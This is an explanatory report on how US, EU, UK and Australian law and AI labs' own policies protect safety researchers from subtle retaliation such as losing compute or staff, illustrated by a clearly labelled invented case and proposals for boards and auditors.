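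The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) was introduced on 15 May 2025 and went to a committee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that two senators proposed nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a defence bill that had passed the full House with a version that had passed only a Senate committee. As of early December, neither the original bill nor the amendment is known to have become law.

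Two other proposals could change the law. The Great American AI Act, a draft with its own whistleblower protections, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Depending on the draft's final wording, the freeze might suspend parts of SB 53. A narrower bill of October 2026, announced in Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

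#### The EU, the UK and Australia

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026, it has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that people who reported such breaches before then had no automatic protection from retaliation, although product safety or data protection rules covered some of them. The EU's AI Office began enforcing the act on the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Insiders can send the office anonymous reports and answer follow-up questions through an online tool described in the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

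Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a powerful general-purpose model has inadequate cybersecurity. They consider it unclear whether the protection covers reports about risks from models that a company uses only internally. The directive covers employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of the report.

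An employee who sues a private company normally has to rely on her own country's law, because a directive binds governments, not employers. Koivula and Koch warned before August that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to their laws. They also cite a 2024 Commission report that found several national laws fell short on what people could report and on protection from retaliation. For now, two employees of the same lab may therefore have different rights if they work in different EU countries. No court is known to have decided a claim of retaliation for an AI Act report since August.

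British and Australian law both protect some warnings about danger even if nobody has broken a law. To be protected in the UK, an employee must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show, for example, that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered. Australia's Corporations Act covers information about a danger to the public.

### Was the harm serious enough?

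In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), the leading American case on harm short of dismissal, the Supreme Court held that an employer's action can count as retaliation if it might have dissuaded a reasonable worker from complaining. Sheila White drove a forklift at a railway yard. After she complained of sexual harassment, the railway moved her to dirtier and heavier track work at the same pay. It later suspended her for 37 days without pay, then reinstated her and repaid the wages. The Court ruled that a jury could find both acts serious enough to meet the test.

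The court excluded petty slights but said that context matters. Not inviting an employee to lunch is normally trivial, but excluding her from a weekly training lunch that helps her career may not be. A researcher whose job includes advising on releases loses much more when the company stops inviting her to the launch review.

White had complained of discrimination, but courts have applied a similar test to whistleblowers. Anthony Menendez, an accountant at the oil services company Halliburton, confidentially reported the company's accounting to the securities regulator. Halliburton then told his colleagues he was the source, and they began to avoid him. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that revealing his name was unlawful retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley, even though Halliburton had not cut his pay or changed his title. The court also left in place an award of $30,000.

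California uses a different test, from *Yanowitz v. L'Oréal* (2005). Elysa Yanowitz, a regional sales manager, refused to dismiss a saleswoman whom her boss considered not attractive enough. She said that managers then asked her staff for complaints about her, criticised her in front of others and refused to discuss the criticism with her. The state's supreme court held that retaliation must materially affect the terms, conditions or privileges of employment. The test covers acts likely to damage an employee's performance or chances of advancement, but not acts that merely upset them.

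The court also let Yanowitz combine the acts, because retaliation may be "a series of subtle, yet damaging, injuries". This is the most useful part of the ruling for someone in Ruth's position. A company might dismiss one refused request for chips as trivial, but it would find it harder to dismiss a year in which she lost her compute, staff and seat.

Even a move to a respectable job can qualify. In *Patten v. Grant Joint Union High School District*, also from 2005, a California appeals court applied the same test to section 1102.5. It held that a jury could find that a school district had harmed a principal by moving her to a smaller school, even though the transfer was officially lateral. If a lab moved a safety researcher to a coding team at the same salary, she could similarly argue that the move harmed her career.

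*Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) made discrimination claims over transfers easier to bring, but not retaliation claims, although lawyers sometimes cite it as easing all transfer claims. Jatonya Muldrow, a police sergeant, said the department moved her out of its intelligence division because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay but lost regular hours, a take-home car and her status with an FBI task force. The Supreme Court ruled that she had to show only "some harm" to a term or condition of her job, not significant harm. It said that *White*'s stricter test still applied to retaliation. *Muldrow* would help Ruth directly only if she claimed that the company had moved her because of her sex, race or another protected characteristic.

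European law is more explicit about subtle harm. Article 19 of the EU directive bans every form of retaliation, including threats and attempts, and gives 15 groups of examples. They include:

- demotion or withholding of promotion, and the transfer of duties;
- withholding of training, and a negative performance assessment;
- intimidation, harassment or ostracism;
- disadvantageous or unfair treatment, and harm to the person's reputation.

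The list doesn't mention denying someone compute, but "disadvantageous or unfair treatment" is broad enough to cover it. The directive also defines retaliation to include omissions, so an employer can retaliate by never sending an invitation or by leaving a request for staff unanswered.

UK law protects a worker from "any detriment" caused by an act or a deliberate failure to act. Courts ask whether a reasonable worker might consider herself disadvantaged. An unjustified sense of grievance doesn't count, but she doesn't have to have lost money. An employer can also be responsible for what her colleagues do to her. Australia's definition of detriment includes changing an employee's duties to her disadvantage, harming her psychologically and damaging her reputation. In 2025 an Australian court ordered the coal company TerraCom to pay A$7.5 million over public statements that harmed a former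 employee who had accused it of falsifying coal test results.

### Who must prove the cause?

An employee's concern is a contributing factor if it played some part in the employer's decision, even a small one. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee has to show that the concern more likely than not played such a part. The employer can still win, but only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the concern.

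In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court settled a dispute about whether the employee also has to prove hostility, ruling unanimously that Trevor Murray did not have to prove "retaliatory intent". Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed bonds for UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to skew it. The supervisor recommended removing Murray from the headcount or moving him to a trading desk job where he would not have to certify anything, and UBS then dismissed him. Under the ruling, an employer that moves someone because reporting a problem made her awkward to work with may break the law even if it bears her no ill will.

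In February 2025 an appeals court threw out the jury's verdict in Murray's favour for a second time, ruling that the judge had described the contributing factor test too loosely. He still had no final award 13 years after UBS dismissed him.

California uses the same two steps for reports under section 1102.5 and SB 53. In *Lawson v. PPG* (2022), a paint salesman said his manager had ordered him to mix the wrong tints so the company could avoid buying back unsold paint. PPG said it had dismissed him for poor sales. The state's supreme court ruled that he did not need to show this reason was false. The ruling helps someone like Ruth, whose poor rating is accurate but incomplete.

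Invented percentages show how much the burden of proof matters. Suppose the evidence suggests a 60 per cent chance that Ruth's message contributed to the cut in her compute, and a 55 per cent chance that the company would have made the same cut without it. Ruth passes the first step because 60 is more than half. The company then fails, because 55 per cent is far from clear and convincing, so Ruth wins. She would lose if she had to prove that the cut would not have happened without her message, because the chance of that is only 45 per cent. US federal law sets that harder test for people who complain of discrimination. (Courts do not put figures on such judgements.)

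#### California's 90-day presumption

Since January 2024, California's SB 497 has provided a rebuttable presumption in favour of an employee's retaliation claim if the employer takes an adverse action within 90 days of protected activity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), an analysis of the bill, explains that the employee initially has to show only that the employer knew of her activity and took adverse action. Once the employer gives a legitimate reason, she has to show that it is a pretext. For a report under section 1102.5, the employer already has to meet the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, and it is not settled how the two rules fit together.

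The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers conduct protected by the chapter containing section 1102.5. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk is in a separate chapter. Section 98.6 also covers the exercise of any right under the code, so a court might well apply the presumption to those reports too, but the text is unclear.

Business groups opposed the bill, arguing that courts already consider timing and that 90 days is not always short enough to suggest a motive. They had a point about compute. If a lab sets budgets every 13 weeks (91 days), someone who raises a concern on a random date has about a 99 per cent chance of going through a budget round within 90 days. But the presumption only requires the company, which has the allocation records, to explain the cut first.

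#### The burden elsewhere

The EU directive has no 90-day limit. Under Article 21, an employee has to establish that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the detriment was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had duly justified grounds. This presumption probably helps someone who can't see the company's records more than anything else in these laws.

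In the UK, an employer accused of retaliation short of dismissal has to show why it acted, and it loses if the disclosure had more than a trivial influence on how it treated the worker. The test for dismissal is stricter, because the disclosure must be the main reason. British law can therefore make subtle retaliation easier to prove than retaliatory dismissal. Under Australia's Corporations Act, a person claiming compensation only needs evidence of a reasonable possibility that the employer harmed her because it believed or suspected she had made a disclosure. The disclosure need only have been part of the reason. The employer then has to disprove the claim.

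### An invented case in California and the EU

Suppose Ruth works for a large developer that has promised, in its published framework, to finish certain tests before every launch. On 30 March 2027 she writes to the executives that the launch date leaves no time to finish them, but the company launches anyway.

In California, her message gives her a far stronger claim than a plea for more time would, because it concerns a duty under SB 53. She also sent it to people with authority over her. The company's best reply is that it had not yet broken its framework on 30 March, and both section 1102.5 and this part of SB 53 refer to a violation. She would be safer if she wrote again after the launch, when the violation had happened. Section 1102.5 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an illegal act, so it would cover her if she refused to sign a false statement that the tests were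 finished. If she reasonably believed that the launch created a catastrophic risk, SB 53 would protect a report of that danger even if there was no violation.

If Ruth works in an EU country, she can rely on the AI Act's requirement that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur as well as those that have happened, so she doesn't have to wait for the launch. But she wrote to the executives directly. Under the directive, people who report internally are supposed to use the company's official channel, so an employer might argue that an ordinary email doesn't qualify. She could avoid that argument by sending the same message through the official channel or to the national authority, which she may approach without reporting internally first.

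Ruth's losses should be enough harm in both places. In California, she can combine them under *Yanowitz* and show that they stopped her doing the work on which the company rated her. Her exclusion from the launch review would be a weaker claim on its own, especially if her job description never mentioned releases. Under the directive, that exclusion alone could count as ostracism, disadvantageous treatment or a transfer of duties.

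The two systems differ more on the cause. The table uses invented dates for each loss.

| Loss | Date | Days after message | Within California's 90 days? | Presumption under the EU directive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cut from 100,000 to 30,000 chip-hours | 1 April | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Three colleagues moved to a product team | 10 May | 41 | Yes | Yes |
| Last invitation to the launch review withdrawn | 24 May | 55 | Yes | Yes |
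| No compute for the next quarter | 30 June | 92 | No | Yes |
| Rating "below expectations" | 15 December | 260 | No | Yes |

She lost all her compute two days after California's limit. If the executives decided on 25 June and told her on the 30th, she could argue that they acted within the limit, but she would need records to prove it. She can still claim for the later losses by showing that her message contributed to them, and a court may accept that the April cut led to the December rating.

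In both places, the company will say that chips were short. In California it would need clear and convincing evidence that Ruth would have lost her chips to the shortage even without her message. Under the directive it would have to justify each measure, and the standard of proof would depend on national law. The company could win in either place with a list of every team's allocation, with reasons written before 30 March. It will probably lose if it can't explain why similar teams kept their chips.

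### Deadlines, remedies and the chances of winning

Subtle retaliation makes deadlines dangerous because each loss may look too small to sue over until the pattern is clear.

| Law | Time limit | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | One year to complain to the Labor Commissioner; generally three years to sue | Reinstatement, lost pay, other damages, legal fees, injunction, penalty of up to $10,000 |
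| California, SB 53 | None stated; the general three-year limit probably applies | Injunction, legal fees and other Labor Code remedies |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 180 days to complain to OSHA | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, special damages and legal costs |
| New York, section 740 | Two years to sue | Reinstatement, lost pay, injunction; punitive damages in the worst cases |
| UK | Three months, lengthened to six by a 2025 act once that change applies | Compensation, including for injury to feelings |
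| EU | Set by each country | Interim relief, reinstatement, compensation |
| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Six years, or three from discovering the key facts if later, up to ten | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |

If Ruth had a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, she would have until 28 September to complain about the cut on 1 April. If she only recognised the retaliation after her poor rating in December, she would be too late. Some laws are more flexible. The court in *Yanowitz* allowed earlier acts to count if they formed part of one continuing course of retaliation, and British tribunals can measure the time limit from the last of a series of similar acts. But an employee can't be sure that a judge will treat five acts as one series when the company describes them as separate business decisions. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower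 Protections* criticises SB 53 for lacking a proper time limit of its own, which adds to the uncertainty.

Back pay, even doubled as the federal bill proposes, does little for someone who still has her salary. Much of a researcher's loss may be in equity, and Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly because the case law on unvested shares is unsettled. Compensation for distress or a damaged career may be worth more, but it is harder to value and usually comes years later.

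An injunction could help Ruth most, because a court can grant one before trial. Under SB 53, she would have to show reasonable cause to believe a violation had occurred. The court must also consider whether the retaliation is frightening other covered employees, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. A judge might be reluctant to decide how a lab divides its chips, but could more easily order the lab to restore her seat in the launch review or not to move anyone else off her team.

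The fines are too small to worry a large lab. California's penalty of $10,000 is 0.002 per cent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large" under SB 53. The bill before Congress has no fine. Gitau and colleagues propose a maximum fine of 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, which would be at least $5 million for such a company. A lab has more reason to fear damages, legal costs and, perhaps most of all, having to disclose internal messages.

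Published success rates for retaliation complaints are low. The legislator who introduced SB 497 told the California Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 that the state had dismissed just over 90 per cent of them, largely because workers could not prove the employer's motive. That figure predates the 90-day presumption and covers every kind of retaliation complaint under the Labor Code, including those about wage disputes. Gitau and colleagues report that officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under Sarbanes-Oxley. The law professor Richard Moberly found that during the act's first three years, only 3.6 per cent of employees won at the first stage, and 6.5 per cent of those who appealed to an administrative judge won there. Congress and the courts have widened the act since those results.

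Some of the dismissed complaints were surely weak or not covered by the law. The rates also leave out many successes, because employers tend to settle the strongest claims, as AECOM did with Walter Tamosaitis. Other claims go to private arbitration, where the public rarely learns the result. Sarbanes-Oxley bars employers from using an agreement signed before the dispute to force claims under the act into arbitration, and the federal AI bill would do the same for claims under it. But a California lab can often enforce such an agreement against a claim under state law. The figures don't separate employees who lost their jobs from those who, like Ruth, kept them.

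## What can a lab, its board or an outside auditor do to prevent it?

Ruth's company could notice her losses within weeks because it holds the records, whereas a court might compensate her years after the launch she warned about. The best evidence on what helps comes from Brown's survey in Australia and New Zealand, which covered how organisations handled reports and how often the people who made them suffered.

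### Assessing the risks when someone reports

Brown asked whether anyone had assessed the risks to the reporter, such as who might turn against her and what they could do. Reporters also rated how management had treated them, from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well). The average was 2.5 if nobody had assessed the risks, 2.8 if somebody did so only after problems arose, and 3.8 if somebody did so as soon as the report came in. Assessing the risks only after problems arose did not reduce repercussions at all.

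Reporters said that early assessment happened in only 9 per cent of cases that purely concerned the public interest and 5 per cent of mixed cases, which also involved a personal grievance. The need was greater in mixed cases, because management tended to treat those reporters worse. A safety concern at a lab can easily become mixed, as Ruth's would if she added that her director always ignored her.

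All 36 organisations that answered Brown's question about risk assessment said they assessed risks, and 26 said they did so immediately. But only 8 per cent of reporters knew of any assessment at any stage, compared with 29 per cent of managers describing cases they knew about. Some organisations may have assessed the risks without telling the reporter, but they would find it hard to protect reporters without asking them what they fear.

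Treatment also worsened as more people learned who had reported. Reporters rated their treatment by management at 3.15 on average if nobody knew they had reported and 1.97 if it was widely known. A lab should therefore tell as few people as possible who made a report, but it can't rely on secrecy, because some employees, like Ruth, sign their messages.

Brown also measured how closely good treatment by management was associated with steps against five risks. In the table, 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

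| Risk that the organisation took steps against | Correlation in managers' and compliance staff's accounts | Correlation in reporters' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment or intimidation | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Isolation or ostracism | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| The reporter's identity becoming known | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Inappropriate management or employment action | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Senior staff turning against the reporter | 0.44 | 0.30 |

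The fourth risk most closely resembles losing compute or a team. Only about one in five managers and compliance staff said anyone had taken at least some steps against this risk.

These correlations do not prove that the steps work. Good management probably leads organisations both to assess risks and to treat people decently. Each person described both the steps and the treatment, so a reporter who felt badly treated may have forgotten or discounted what the organisation did for her. Managers may have described their own handling of a case too favourably, which could explain why the correlations are higher in their answers. Retaliation could also be partly responsible for the loss of secrecy, since someone who suffers it may tell colleagues.

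Organisations could get better evidence from a trial, randomly assigning reporters to an immediate risk assessment or the usual handling. If the assessment cut the share of reporters who are mistreated from 42 per cent, the figure in Brown's survey, to 30 per cent, then by a standard calculation the trial would need about 250 reporters in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No single lab is likely to have that many, so several would have to take part.

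Early assessment takes few enough resources to be worth doing without such proof. The evidence for relying on a written policy is much weaker. Brown found no sign that reporters generally fared better where the organisation's policy was stronger. Reporters faced slightly more repercussions where support policies were more elaborate, possibly because organisations with a bad record write longer policies. A strong policy seemed to help where staff had little confidence in management, but reporters generally did better where staff knew how the process worked and believed that management took it seriously.

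### Checking what the reporter has lost

A general promise not to retaliate is hard to enforce. A lab could instead record an employee's compute, staff, access to models, regular meetings and latest performance rating on the day she raises a concern, and check them again after 3, 6 and 12 months. It should do the same for a few similar teams for comparison.

Here is how the first check might look for Ruth, who sent her message on 30 March. The figures are invented.

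| | Ruth, January–March | Ruth, April–June | Four similar teams, January–March | Four similar teams, April–June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 100,000 | 30,000 | 400,000 | 380,000 |
| Staff, excluding team leaders | 3 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Invitations to launch reviews | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Latest rating | Met expectations | None due | All met expectations | None due |

The similar teams lost 5 per cent of their compute. If Ruth had lost the same share, she would have had 95,000 chip-hours, so the general shortage doesn't explain the other 65,000 she lost. Whoever does the check should ask which project received those hours, who decided this and when. The answers might show that the company had a legitimate reason for moving them.

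If there is no good answer, the company can still repair most of the damage. If it gives Ruth back her staff and 100,000 chip-hours a quarter from July, she can finish four more studies by December and meet six of her eight goals rather than two. A check in September would show whether the company had done so, and the 12-month check would cover her December rating.

The checks would also raise false alarms. Checking four measures three times makes 12 comparisons for each reporter. If each comparison had a 5 per cent chance of looking suspicious for an innocent reason, independently of the others, 46 per cent of reporters would trigger at least one alarm without any retaliation. A lab with 40 reporters a year would have about 18 such cases. At a day's work each, the lab could look into all of them, but an alarm should start an inquiry, not count as a finding against the manager.

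A more serious problem is that the people who gather the figures may learn who reported. The lab can avoid this by recording the same figures for all technical staff every quarter. Its computer systems could do most of this automatically, and only the person responsible for the checks would need to know whose figures to examine.

A determined manager could evade a check that only counts chip-hours and staff. He could give Ruth the same number of chip-hours on older chips, or replace three experienced engineers with three trainees. He could also wait until the year of checks is over. So the checker should ask Ruth at each check what she can no longer do, and let her request another check after the year ends.

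Managers can prevent some misunderstandings before anyone checks for retaliation. According to Whistleblower Network News, the Ethics Resource Center advises teaching supervisors that an employee who has just reported something may misread unrelated decisions as retaliation. If Ruth's director already knows in March that a reorganisation is coming, he should show her the dated plan.

### Making it harder to punish someone

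A lab could require a second approval for any transfer, budget cut or low rating that affects someone within a year after she reports a concern. The second approver would have to be someone who doesn't answer to anyone she criticised. Brown describes the case of Sally McDow, head of compliance at a division of an Australian energy company, who said that managers had asked her to falsify audit findings. By her account, the company then gave senior people implicated in the cover-up important roles in the investigation. The company dismissed her and later settled her reprisal claim.

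A second approval slows managers down, and a poor performer might raise a concern to gain a year's protection. The reviewer should therefore quickly approve a decision that the manager can show he planned before the concern was raised. It is harder to stop a manager from avoiding the review by doing nothing. If he never fills a vacancy or never nominates Ruth for promotion, the reviewer has no decision to approve, so Ruth also needs the right to ask for a review of what he hasn't done.

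A lab could promise its safety researchers a minimum share of its compute. The dispute over OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge shows why the lab must specify what the percentage is a share of, and over what period. A usable version might be: "Each quarter, safety research gets at least 5 per cent of the chip-hours the company uses for all research and training, and unused hours carry over." If the company used 40 million chip-hours in a quarter, safety research would get at least 2 million.

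If the company reserves chips for safety research, it gives up whatever else it could have done with them, which may be considerable during a shortage. Executives could evade the promise by counting routine product testing as safety research, so the rule has to define what counts. They could also meet the minimum for the group while giving one outspoken researcher nothing. A guaranteed budget therefore protects a field of work much better than it protects a person, and Ruth would still need her own baseline check.

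Written reasons would help with individual refusals. Whoever rejects a request for compute, staff or model access would record the date, their name, the reason and which project had priority. If each record took five minutes and a lab refused 200 requests a quarter, this would take executives about 17 hours a quarter. Executives might give "capacity constraints" as the reason every time, but naming the competing project makes that reason possible to check. The lab should also treat a request as refused if nobody answers within, say, ten working days. Otherwise executives could avoid giving a reason by not replying.

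Finally, the launch procedure could give the head of testing a right to attend every launch review and have her objection recorded in the minutes. This may lengthen meetings, and another person in the room could leak a secret. Executives could also decide on the launch beforehand and use the meeting to confirm it, so the minutes should record when they decided and what test results they had. The right should belong to the post so that it survives a change of staff. But a manager could then remove Ruth from the meeting by moving her to another job, so that transfer should need the second approval.

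### What the companies' own policies cover

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the only such policy among the main AI companies that outsiders can read in full. It defines retaliation as any adverse action that is taken because someone used the policy or is intended to discourage people from raising concerns. Its examples include demotion, reduced responsibilities and "a pattern of intentionally isolating you". The policy therefore explicitly covers exclusion and some reassignments, but a loss of compute or staff would have to fall under the general definition.

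The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Managers need some such exception, but it would cover Ruth's poor rating even if the rating resulted from a retaliatory cut to her compute.

The policy distinguishes between misconduct, which OpenAI investigates, and AI safety concerns, which it reviews. For misconduct, including retaliation, the investigator usually comes from the compliance, employee relations or security teams, after a check for conflicts of interest. The investigator then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. The policy does not specify who that manager would be if the complaint is about a senior executive.

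When compliance staff review a safety concern, they work with experts on the subject to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may take the concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation. That makes sense for an honest disagreement about a launch, but it means Ruth's message might produce no findings that she could later cite.

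OpenAI may also contact an employee 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask whether she has suffered retaliation. This is the closest thing in the policy to a baseline check, but it applies to "certain types of concerns", such as harassment and retaliation itself. The policy does not list safety concerns. Even if Ruth qualified and her case closed on 29 April, OpenAI would contact her between 29 May and 13 June. She could report her lost compute, her lost staff and the withdrawn invitation of 24 May, but nobody would check again when she received her December rating.

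OpenAI's policy lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. The company therefore had a written rule that might cover its safety researchers' Signal chats months before it dismissed three of the researchers in October 2026. It is unclear whether the rule applies to conversations on personal phones.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit based in Germany that supports insiders at AI companies, had criticised OpenAI's earlier policy on raising concerns and discussed its criticisms with the company. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new version wholly or partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations and is the most comprehensive policy from any leading AI company. But it still offers no appeal, and it is unclear how independent the compliance team is from the legal department and executives. The policy also omits several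 duties under SB 53, including monthly updates to the person who reported, though OpenAI may perform them anyway.

AIWI warns that raising a concern internally may increase the risk of retaliation, and cites research finding that internal whistleblowers bring more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. That figure only weakly supports the warning, because about 96 per cent of the Americans in the 2009 survey who reported a concern went to someone inside the company first. Internal reporters would therefore make up most of the cases even if reporting internally were no riskier than reporting externally.

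The other companies are harder to compare. In answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but did not make them public. Anthropic has since released a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework and promised to publish its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. That page also lists the institute's scores for whether companies state that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety concerns.

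The table combines those scores with the ratings in AIWI's *AI Companies* as of mid-2026. The last column comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. Its governance score covers matters such as who makes decisions, who audits them and whether staff can speak up.

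| Company | Full whistleblowing policy public? | Outcomes of reports published? | Agreements allow safety reports (out of 10) | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | 7 | 35% |
| Anthropic | No, but promised | No | 10 | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | 7 (Google) | 12% |
| Meta | No | No | 0 | 15% |
| xAI | No | No | 0 | 16% |
| Microsoft | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | 25% |

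A zero in the fourth column means that the company has not publicly disclosed such a protection, though it may have one. AIWI's *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* likewise says that its ratings cover only transparency, not how well a company protects people or whether it has retaliated before. Given Brown's finding about written policies, staff are not necessarily safest at the company with the best written policy.

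Still, employees can hold a company to a policy it has published, though published outcomes would reveal much more. A lab could state each year how many people raised concerns, how many later complained of retaliation and how many of those complaints it upheld. None of the five companies AIWI rated in the table does this.

Anthropic's framework comes closest to a commitment on resources. It makes one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic credit for this post, which most other companies lack, but found it unclear whether the officer makes the decisions or checks them. The framework also gives no figure for "sufficient", so a researcher refused compute would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken its commitment.

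Laws are needed too, partly because companies can change their own policies at any time. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. That concern is legitimate, but it doesn't apply to a rule against reducing an employee's compute because she talked to her own manager.

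### What a board can do

The chief executive makes many of the decisions that safety staff object to, so only the board is senior enough to protect those staff. Brown, working with the Australian Institute of Company Directors, surveyed 118 directors. Sixty per cent thought a board should receive regular reports on all whistleblowing cases, but only 36 per cent said their management provided them. Twenty-nine per cent said a board committee actively oversaw the process.

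According to AIWI, SB 53 requires quarterly reports on whistleblowing to a lab's officers and directors. They should also ask how whistleblowers' resources have changed compared with other people's, because a count of open and closed cases would reveal little about subtle retaliation. This comparison can be made without naming anyone. If 5 of 12 whistleblowers had lost more than a quarter of their compute in the past year, compared with 10 of 100 similar staff, the directors would have good reason to ask for the files.

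The board should also control the pay and dismissal of whoever runs the checks. At Barclays, the chief executive, Jes Staley, got involved when the board received anonymous letters with allegations about him. He told the bank's security staff to find out who had written them. British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, and a New York regulator fined the bank $15 million, but he kept his job. A lab's security team should know in advance that it must refuse such an order and tell the board.

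Employees also need a safe way to contact the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him a formal warning after he sent some of its directors a memo about security. A lab could prevent that kind of dispute by naming a director whom any employee may approach and stating what confidential material employees may share with that director.

Support from senior leaders can help someone who reports misconduct stay and advance. Dennis Gentilin reported false accounting on a trading desk at National Australia Bank, whose losses eventually reached A$360 million. He stayed for another 12 years and went on to lead a team. He credits the senior leaders and colleagues who kept giving him opportunities, but also luck, because everyone associated with the misconduct resigned or was dismissed. Ruth would probably have to keep working with the executives who overruled her, so her board would need to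 monitor how she is treated for longer.

### What outside auditors could check

An outside auditor can compare records that individual employees never see. The most useful test would be to compare the compute, staff, access and ratings of everyone who raised a concern in the past two years, including people who have left, with those of similar colleagues. The auditor could also compare refused requests with approved ones, and check invitations to launch reviews against the list of people entitled to attend.

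A small sample of files would not be enough. If 40 people at a lab have reported concerns and the lab has retaliated against four of them, an auditor who picks ten of their files at random has a 30 per cent chance of missing all four cases. Examining all 40 files is feasible and avoids this problem. The auditor should also interview staff without their managers' knowledge, since managers at Hanford escorted employees to an earlier review.

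Auditors also have a responsibility to the employees who help them. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with its outside auditor, METR. Before an audit begins, the lab and the auditor could agree in writing on what staff may disclose and who decides in doubtful cases. The auditor could then check after 3, 6 and 12 months what has happened to the employees it was in contact with.

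Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors very soon. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, support the White House accord of September 2026; Microsoft has not signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor assesses it independently, and a committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them.

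According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

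All the controls listed in the accord concern models, so an auditor could satisfy its reported terms without asking how a company treats the people who test those models. But under the accord, the internal team is also supposed to make sure that the company fixes the problems the team finds. A team that has lost its compute or its access to models cannot do that, so an auditor would have good grounds to examine the team's resources and what happened to members who raised problems. The board committee could explicitly ask the auditor to do this.

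The audits' usefulness will depend on who chooses the auditor, whether it can see personnel and compute records, whether staff can speak to it in private and whether the public will see its findings. The reported commitments leave all of this open. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies had committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference. An auditor that depends on executives for its next contract may also hesitate to criticise them. Labs could reduce both problems by having the board committee appoint the auditor for a fixed term, and by agreeing in advance that executives may remove trade secrets from the published report but not conclusions.
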